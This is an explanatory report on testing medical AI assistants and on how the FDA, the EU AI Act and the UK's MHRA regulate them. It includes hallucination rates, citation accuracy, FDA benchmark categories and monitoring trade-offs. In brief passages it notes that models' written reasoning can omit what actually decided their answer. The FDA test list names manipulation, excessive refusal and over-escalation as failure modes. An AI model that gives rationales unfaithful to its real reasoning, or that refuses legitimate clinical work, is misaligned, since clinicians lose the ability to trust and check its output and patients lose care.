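An assistant should be compared with what it replaces. Doctors can otherwise look up a drug dose on the label, which takes a minute and is almost always right, so an assistant that is wrong 3% of the time makes things worse unless the doctor checks the label anyway. For a second opinion on a difficult case, the comparison is with the doctor's unaided plan, and the trials suggest that current models improve on it. Someone who can't get an appointment may otherwise rely on a web search or get no advice.

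NOHARM includes doing nothing as a reference, and this had the potential for severe harm in 37% of its cases, more than any of the models. Doing better than that is a weak test, since the cases came from patients whose doctors were already seeking help for them. But the comparison shows that a tool with a severe error rate of 10% doesn't necessarily do more harm than good.

For a tool that people use instead of other care, the comparison is a weighted average. If a share *q* of users would otherwise have seen a doctor and the rest would have done nothing, the tool reduces severe harm overall when

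$$h_{\text{AI}} < q\,h_{\text{doctor}}+(1-q)\,h_{\text{nothing}}$$

where each *h* is the share of patients exposed to severe harm. Suppose it is 10% with the tool, 5% with a doctor and 37% with nothing. If 80% of users would otherwise have seen a doctor, the right-hand side is 11.4%, and the tool does slightly more good than harm. If 90% would have, it is 8.2%, and the tool does more harm than good. The first two percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *q* for a medical chatbot.

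The average also does not show who bears the risk. In the example with 80%, only the 20% who had no doctor benefit, while the other 80% double their risk by staying at home. A developer that wanted the benefit without the added risk would try to make the chatbot send people to a doctor whenever one is available.

### What each kind of test allows someone to claim

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed its own stages of testing. Judged by the evidence alone, a good result in each kind of study supports a different claim:

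| Study | Claim that a good result supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model can recognise correct medical answers. | It can advise on a real patient. |
| Altered questions and repeated runs | Its score doesn't depend on one format or one lucky attempt. | Its errors are harmless. |
| Clinician-written rubrics | Its written replies contain most of what doctors want in them. | People act correctly on the replies. |
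| Harm-scored cases | Following its advice on similar cases would seldom be dangerous. | Doctors who use it make fewer dangerous decisions. |
| Randomised study with the public | People choose better with the tool than without it in the scenarios tested. | People who are ill do the same. |
| Randomised study with clinicians on written cases | Clinicians write better plans with the tool. | They do so with a waiting room full of patients. |
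| Retrospective test on real records | The tool copes with real data to the extent measured. | Using it improves care. |
| Controlled study in a working service | Clinicians in that service make fewer errors with the tool. | Patients live longer or recover faster. |

To support the last claim in the table, a trial would have to follow patients long enough to count deaths, hospital admissions or recoveries. Penda's study measured short-term outcomes and found no significant difference.

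Every claim also applies only to the version and setting tested. Penda's results are for GPT-4o in one piece of software in Nairobi, so a hospital elsewhere that buys a product with a newer model would be extrapolating from them. The newer model is probably better on average, but the hospital would still need to test it on its own patients, because a change in the instructions or the patient record can introduce errors that the earlier version didn't make.

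## Working out what United States regulators require

Whether a developer must test an assistant before selling it in the United States depends mainly on whether it is legally a medical device, meaning a product with an intended medical purpose. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and all but the simplest generally need its permission before they go on sale. Software that isn't a medical device doesn't need this permission, even if it hallucinates often. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

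### Four criteria for software that is not a device

The most important exemption here comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. Such software gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that aren't in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

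| Criterion | What the software may do | What makes it a device |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Use text and single results, such as one potassium level | Analysing a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings |
| Medical information | Display or analyse patient records, guidelines, studies and drug labels | Relying on other kinds of data, or on information that nobody has verified |
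| Support for a professional | Offer options to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist | Advising patients or carers, or directing the professional's decision |
| Independent review | Show the professional the basis for a recommendation, so that she can use her own judgement | Hiding the basis, or supporting a decision that leaves no time to review it |

Under the input criterion, a picture counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. A holiday photograph would count if a program assessed a mole in it. Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA lets exempt software interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results, but it treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. It acknowledges a continuum between the two.

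### What a clinician must be able to see

For anyone who has to check an assistant's answers, the independent-review criterion is the important one. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four things:

1. The product's purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers.
2. The information it needs about a patient, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and how good the data must be.
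3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It should describe the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the tool suits her own patients.
4. The facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The developer should also identify guidelines by date or version and put the most relevant information first, so that a doctor doesn't have to search a long document for the basis of a recommendation. The developer should provide that basis even when the software is complex or involves trade secrets. Developers may choose another approach if it still lets the professional review the recommendation independently.

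Two of the agency's examples differ in only a few details. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program does not count as a device because it explains how it selected the studies, gives the full reports with a summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on the drug labels. The depression program is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, the best-matching studies or the warnings.

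A third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and publishes a summary of its performance, it fails because the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used or which variables drove the result. She also can't tell whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or how breast density and ethnicity were distributed in them.

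The fourth item in the list would help the doctor catch an invented premise, such as the diuretic that the hypothetical 74-year-old with low sodium never took. If ordinary software copied her drug list from the record and displayed it beside the recommendation, the doctor would see that the diuretic wasn't on it. If the language model wrote the list, the invented drug might appear there too.

### Why urgent decisions fail

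The FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review a software recommendation for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because it expects automation bias to be worse when she has to act before she can consider other information. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or decides whether to transfer a stroke patient is therefore a device, even if it fully explains its recommendations.

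The agency doesn't specify how many hours or days separate urgent from non-urgent. A program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. Estimates of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant are also acceptable. But software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital care is a device, and the agency's example includes no time limit. A tool that predicts a stroke within a month would fall somewhere between these cases.

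Clinicians can lack time outside emergencies too. In the FDA's examples that qualify, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. Checking an answer with dozens of references, like a typical one from OpenEvidence, takes far longer than an ordinary appointment allows. The FDA doesn't explain whether such an answer would still qualify.

### The new leniency for a single recommendation

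Under the professional-support criterion, software may list options, ranked or unranked, but giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive makes it a device. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For instance, a program could recommend one approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

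This leniency removes the incentive that a strict rule would give developers to pad answers with options no doctor should choose. But a doctor who sees only one option may have less reason to think of others. The agency could also withdraw the leniency without a new law, because it is only a decision not to enforce.

The FDA's leniency toward software that gives only one option is hard to apply to language models. In one example, the software may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but a model can sound certain even when the alternatives are more likely than that. The hypothetical man with the swollen calf might have had either a skin infection or a blood clot, so an assistant that named only the infection wouldn't qualify for the leniency. The doctor would learn this only by working out the diagnosis herself. The FDA also doesn't say who decides in advance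 that only one option is appropriate.

### One assistant in four versions

Suppose a hospital has an assistant for patients with chest symptoms that its developer sells in four versions. All four could run on the same language model.

| Version | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, with a guideline-based diagnosis for a doctor to revise. | Not a device, or a device that the FDA leaves alone, if it also passes independent review | It works from text and supports a professional. |
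| It also examines the CT scan and measures a nodule. | Device | It analyses a medical image. |
| It predicts from the record whether the patient will have a heart attack within 24 hours. | Device | The decision is too urgent for independent review. |
| It gives its advice to the patient. | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce | The user is not a health care professional. |

According to the FDA, the first version of the radiology summary becomes a device if the diagnosis rests on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A language model draws partly on its training text, and the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers typically cannot know everything in such a dataset. The first version probably has a stronger case for not being a device if it retrieves the relevant guideline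 and has the model apply it. Even then, the model may add something from its training, which the guidance does not address.

In the fourth version, a lot depends on what the developer intends and advertises. MedTech Dive reports that general commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, although millions of people ask them about their health. Some features in medical products also don't go through FDA review. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the agency.

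These categories are a poor guide to accuracy. A well-tested image reader could make fewer mistakes than an exempt text assistant that nobody outside the company has examined. A product can also contain both kinds of function, and the FDA then assesses the part that is a device.

### Whether citations or a generated rationale are enough

Citations alone probably don't satisfy the independent-review criterion. They identify documents, but they don't show how the developer validated the tool, how the tool chose the documents or which facts about the patient were missing. The depression program failed the criterion partly because users could not read the full studies, so an assistant that cites articles behind a paywall may have the same problem in a hospital without a subscription.

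The FDA sets no minimum for citation precision, and it doesn't tell developers to check that each source supports the sentence that cites it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, around half of the real articles that general models cited didn't support the sentences that cited them. The statute concerns what the developer intends the software to enable. It doesn't require evidence that doctors open the sources, although a defender of the criterion could argue that those who do will discover the mismatch, which the law is meant to make possible. The agency suggests usability testing only for "some cases".

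It is more doubtful whether a rationale generated by the model would satisfy the FDA. The agency says it helps to see how the logic applied to a particular patient, for example by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline. A language model can easily write a paragraph that looks like this. However, the FDA objected to the mammogram software because doctors could not learn which variables "influenced the recommendations". Taken literally, this calls for a true account of what produced the output, and models' reasoning traces often leave out the hint that decided their answer. The guidance includes no test of whether a rationale reflects how the model reached its answer, and none of its worked examples is a chatbot that explains itself. A careful developer would have ordinary software display the inputs, the matching guideline criteria and the missing values, and would offer the model's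 rationale only as an extra.

An assistant that accepts any question has no single purpose or patient population for its developer to describe, whereas the developer of a program that ranks cancer drugs can state its purpose and validation results. The assistant may also receive a question about long-term cholesterol treatment and, a minute later, one about a patient who is having a stroke. The guidance doesn't settle whether a warning against emergency use would keep such a product exempt.

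### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device

Published accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI-enabled device. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites a clearance (K253281) that UpDoc, which makes software that follows up with patients between visits, received on 23 December 2025. According to Innolitics, the clearance covers a narrow function that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. It came through the 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

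Both accounts could be right if they use different definitions of a generative device. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside. In 2024 the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". If a fixed protocol makes the clinical decision and the model only handles the conversation, the agency may not count the product as generative. But the conversation is arguably integral to a product that works by talking to patients. The clearance record for K253281 should show what the agency reviewed. On either account, a vendor could not truthfully cite this clearance as approval for a chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice.

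Two other kinds of FDA recognition are easy to mistake for authorisation. A breakthrough designation gives a promising device priority during development and review. The agency has granted it to features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary. The agency's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

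### The 2024 advisory committee

The FDA began consulting publicly on generative devices in November 2024, when it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to evaluate them. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records that the committee wanted developers to report the rates of hallucinations and other errors, how severe the errors were, and how reproducible the outputs were. The committee also wanted automated monitoring for hallucinations and resulting injuries after a product went on sale. It thought that patients might need to know when a generative device had contributed to their care, and that users might need a warning that the same question could produce different answers.

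Speakers at the public hearing disagreed about how strict the rules should be. According to the FDA record, a Dr Steinbrook wanted the agency to presume that some generative devices belong in Class III, the highest-risk class. Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, asked developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

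On 18 August 2026, the FDA followed up with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is a discussion paper, not guidance. It sets no evidence requirements, and the agency says it doesn't address whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the discussion paper leaves the exemption for decision support unchanged.

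The FDA proposes to rank the risk of a function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The agency's examples, as Innolitics and Crowell & Moring report them, include these:

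| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Action | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A developer could not lower the risk much by rewording the output. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. Functions for patients might rank as higher risk because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can start with general information and end by telling someone what to do. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as a safety failure.

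The grid leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that it doesn't show whether a function is a device, how much evidence each position requires or how the positions correspond to the three existing classes. The grid also doesn't account for how often a device is wrong. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, compares the independence axis to the probability of harm in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), because a person has less chance to catch an error when a device acts alone. But an information tool that often hallucinates could cause more harm than an autonomous one that is rarely wrong, so the grid makes sense only alongside the proposed tests.

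### Ten kinds of benchmark test

The FDA would evaluate a generative device somewhat as medicine evaluates a new doctor, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. It reasons that nobody can test every question an open-ended device might receive. The exams would cover ten elements, and the developer would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics reproduces the list:

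| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | False reassurance, and too little or too much escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving in to manipulation, drifting off task or refusing too much |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and interactions |
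| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses for weight and kidney function, and unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Understandable language, empathy and automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of inputs |
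| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Differences by demographics, dialect and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Noticing tool errors, and asking a person before an irreversible step |

None of the ten elements has hallucination in its name, although the 2024 committee had asked for hallucination rates. The closest is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence in each and 150 are correct, its accuracy is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. An average can hide this problem, because overconfidence about rare drugs may cancel out excessive caution about common ones. Developers should therefore report calibration separately for the kinds of question that doctors are most likely to look up.

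The reproducibility test would detect inconsistency in models like the one that reviewed NHS medication records, which could find no problem with a patient's records in one run and flag the same patient in the next. A device could do well on this test and still give the same wrong dose every time.

The tests would apply to the finished product as users receive it, not to the language model alone. This is sensible because adding a search step or changing the instructions can greatly alter the hallucination rate. Graders would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of its underlying model. Innolitics reports that the FDA would expect the same independence when a language model grades the answers.

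### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Because benchmarks may miss problems that arise in real use, the agency would add some form of clinical evidence. It describes five approaches, which expose patients to progressively more risk:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on inputs from past patients. The NHS medication study was of this kind.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs on current cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care.
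3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow patients or clinicians who use the device.

Some devices would not need a prospective study. When a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The median clinician would be a less demanding standard than perfection, and arguably a fairer one if the alternative to the device is an ordinary doctor.

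The FDA asks how many cases such studies need. For rare, dangerous errors the answer is a lot. If a device makes no dangerous error in *n* independent cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\ge\frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a dangerous-error rate of 1% takes about 300 cases with no such errors, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Shadow deployment can easily supply that many inputs, but clinicians still have to judge the outputs.

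### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring afterwards

The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. A developer could also submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, which could let it make specified changes later without applying again. The company that supplies the underlying language model may also change it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA suggests that these suppliers could voluntarily submit a confidential file describing the model and its known failures. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

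Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours trading studies before launch for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version in one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lower costs before launch, but the argument also has some merit for patients, because the original evidence becomes outdated when software changes every few months.

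The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Monitoring can also miss rare errors. If 0.1% of answers are dangerous and clinicians review a random 500 each month, each month's review has about a 39% chance of including at least one. Some harms also appear slowly, such as a cancer left untreated after false reassurance. The trade therefore seems easier to defend for functions like the poison ivy advice, where mistakes are minor and soon obvious.

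It may not happen anyway. Lenz points out that existing guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She adds that the new controls may require new legal powers.

### What the comments asked for, and who should answer for errors

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, a report by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports more than 500 submissions with widely varying advice.

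Business groups mostly accept the risk axes but want to limit their reach. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two-axis structure but wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition, and warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

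Patient advocates worry more about the products the paper leaves out. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring after sale and called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

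Provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It also supported change control plans and sandboxes, in which federal and state authorities would let companies try products under supervision.

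The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA's November 2026 issue brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. All of these groups have an interest in where the blame falls, but it makes sense for them to share it. In the hypothetical case of the wrong dose for a patient with poor kidney function, the developer could have measured how often its tool quoted the wrong dosing table, the hospital could have connected the kidney result to the prescribing software, and the doctor could have read the label. Holding only the doctor or only the developer responsible would give the other less reason to guard against the next mistake.

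The exemption for decision support makes this harder to settle. A developer avoids FDA review because the doctor is expected to rely on her own judgement, so she is the main safeguard for tools the agency hasn't examined. New rules for generative devices would not change that, because exempt software is not legally a device. Courts and state law, not the FDA, mostly decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

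### Disclosure rules for health record software, and state laws

A separate federal rule can require disclosure even when software is exempt from device regulation. The federal health-IT office published this rule, HTI-1, in January 2024. From January 2025, it required developers of certified patient-record systems to give users information about the predictive decision-support tools they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including the intended use, the training data, validation results and how the developer maintains the tool. It doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser.

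In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health-record software. A hospital should check whether they are still in force when it signs a contract. It can also require the same disclosures in the contract, so that it still receives them if the requirements are removed.

State laws mostly concern what patients are told and what AI may do without a professional:

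- Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to include a disclaimer in messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, with instructions for reaching a person. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.
- Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment.
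- Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own since August 2025.
- Utah has moved in the other direction, with pilots that let AI systems issue or renew some prescriptions.

None of these laws sets a maximum hallucination rate. California's exception for reviewed messages relies on the reviewer noticing invented statements. A doctor who compares the draft with the patient's record may well notice one, but a doctor who reads only for tone and spelling probably won't.

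## Working out what European, British and international rules require

In the United States, a developer can keep some decision-support software out of FDA review by showing the doctor the basis for each recommendation. The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Its law normally treats software that advises on a patient's diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and the maker has to pass a review and help users understand the output.

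### When an assistant is a device, and when it is high-risk

Whether software counts as a medical device depends almost entirely on its intended purpose, meaning what the maker claims it does. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) bases this on official guidance that the EU revised in June 2025. Software that only stores documents or runs a simple search falls outside the rules, while rapath's *Software & SaMD classification* lists individualised treatment recommendations as a device function. So a tool that finds guidelines may be exempt, but one that takes a patient's kidney result and returns a dose is not. Many assistants do both, depending on what the doctor types. A maker that advertises only literature search can argue that its product falls outside the rules, even if some users paste in patient details.

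Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation then sets the risk class. As the Johner Institute quotes it, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible deterioration in health, class IIb if they could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class IIa otherwise. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* gives an example from the official guidance, which puts software that analyses images for melanoma in class III. Read literally, the rule could put a dosing assistant in class III too, since a wrong dose can kill.

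A device's class affects how it is treated under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 6(1), a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. Devices in class IIa and above need this assessment, so nearly all AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment is high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) adds that the AI Act doesn't change the device's own class. A hospital can therefore use the "high-risk" label to see which duties apply, but even a tool in a fairly low class, IIa, can have that label.

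### Logs, information and human oversight

Three of the duties for high-risk systems directly concern checking. The first is automatic logging. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, support monitoring after sale, and let the hospital monitor the system in use. The Act lists in detail what to record only for certain biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other features. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises makers to decide what to log based on the risk assessment and the intended purpose.

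A useful log for an assistant that cites sources would record the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the time and the software version. Without the passages, nobody could tell whether the search had fetched the wrong dosing table or the model had misread the right one.

Makers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. If a false reassurance delays a cancer diagnosis by a year, the record of it may be gone by the time the cancer is diagnosed. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so the maker of a cancer tool has good reason to keep logs longer.

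The second duty is to provide information. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the intended purpose, the expected level of accuracy and how the maker measured it, and any known circumstances that could lower it. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of patients and help users interpret the output. A maker could satisfy the accuracy item with a benchmark score, because Article 13 doesn't mention hallucination or specify a unit. The instructions go to the hospital, and a doctor using the assistant on a ward may never see them.

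The third is human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the wording is weak, because a doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong dose. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises a fair question. Inspecting a training certificate would be easy but uninformative. It would be much more convincing to measure how often clinicians reject deliberately wrong advice, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

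Many assistants run on another company's model, so the device maker may not have the information required for these duties. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the device maker needs. This requirement applies to general-purpose models even when their developers release them openly. The FDA has only suggested that model suppliers file this information voluntarily.

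### The right to an explanation mostly leaves devices out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that this right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A device that is high-risk only because of Article 6(1) isn't on the list, so if a medical assistant is such a device, patients have no right under Article 86 to know why it recommended a treatment.

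Devices whose use is also listed in Annex III, such as those that triage emergency patients, are an exception. If such a system put a patient at the back of the queue, the patient could have a claim. Even then, the hospital would have to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not how the model computed its output.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on logs, information and oversight were due to start for medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to August 2028. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

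| Duty | When it applies to a clinicians' assistant that is a device |
|---|---|
| Medical device rules | Now |
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | Now, though the law no longer requires a sufficient level |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated output | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
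| Logs, information for users and human oversight under the AI Act | From 2 August 2028 |

Products on the market before August 2028 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A product qualifies if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then, so a maker could launch in July 2028 and keep selling the unchanged product afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An assistant whose developer replaces the language model every few months may lose the exemption much sooner. The rule also gives makers a reason to delay improvements, even ones that would lower the hallucination rate.

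In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sought to simplify the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws. Products in Section A of that list must meet the high-risk duties directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products in Section B, and the duties come through the product's own law instead. The omnibus moved only machinery to Section B. If lawmakers moved medical devices there too, Articles 12 to 14 would no longer bind their makers directly, and the dates above would matter less.

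Until August 2028, then, a European hospital that wants logs of an assistant's answers mostly has to ask for them in the contract.

### What the British regulator's trials found

Great Britain regulates software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate language models. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tried out the rules on real products in its AI Airlock programme. Developers tested their devices with regulators and clinicians, and nobody used the output to treat patients. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the four products that completed the pilot, out of 40 applications.

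One of them, SmartGuideline, resembles an assistant a hospital might buy. It answers clinicians' questions from a database of British guidelines and drug information and refers to the original documents. Its developer, AutoMedica, compared it with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors asked one of the two systems questions drawn from the guidelines and the national drug formulary, without knowing which one they were using, and evaluators checked every answer.

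| Test | System | Questions | Hallucinations | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

Zero in 436 is a strong result, and it makes a true hallucination rate above about 0.7% unlikely for questions like these. But the test favoured SmartGuideline because the questions came from the kinds of document it holds. ChatGPT-4o lacked that database, and 8 of its 23 hallucinations involved an incorrect guideline source. The test also doesn't show how SmartGuideline responds when British guidelines don't cover a question.

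The early version's safety rules were so strict that small changes in wording could stop it from answering, and the later version still had this problem to some extent. It answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

The pilot calls these failures omissions, but it counts only cases with no answer at all. An answer that gave the right dose but left out a contraindication would pass, although that failure may be more dangerous because doctors notice when they get no answer.

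AutoMedica then scored the risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9 and SmartGuideline 2 × 1 = 2. SmartGuideline's score is too low. Its hallucinations received the lowest severity because there were none, but the severity of an error doesn't depend on how often it happens. A dose invented by SmartGuideline could do as much harm as one invented by ChatGPT. With the same severity of 3 and the lowest likelihood, SmartGuideline's hallucinations alone would score 3, which is still far below ChatGPT-4o's 9.

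To test consistency, AutoMedica ran 1,000 queries ten times each. Answers to the same query were on average 94% or 97% similar in meaning, depending on the measure, and differed mostly in phrasing. These scores suggest that the general content was consistent, but the measures compare whole passages, so two answers that differ only in "250 mg" and "500 mg" could score as nearly identical. A test for a dosing tool should compare the numbers separately.

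### Clinicians want explanations, but the pilot didn't test whether they help

OncoFlow, another product in the pilot, extracts facts from cancer patients' reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. Its developers expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and language models to perform better. The rule-based software performed so poorly that there was little trade-off to consider. The best configurations extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy and retrieved the relevant guidelines with 92% accuracy. The MHRA also gives a hallucination rate of 3.4%, without saying what it is a percentage of.

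The team used two established methods, SHAP and LIME, to estimate which facts had most influenced the output. For data extraction, these were the spread of the cancer and the status of a protein called HER2. The team also had the model write out its reasoning and found that this made errors easier to trace.

Sixteen clinicians answered a survey about what they wanted to see:

- Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary.
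- Twelve called it "extremely important" to understand the AI's reasoning.
- Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning.

This is evidence that the clinicians want explanations. Nobody planted errors to test whether they caught more with an explanation than without one. The experiments with hints also suggest that written reasoning might not give them the logic they asked for.

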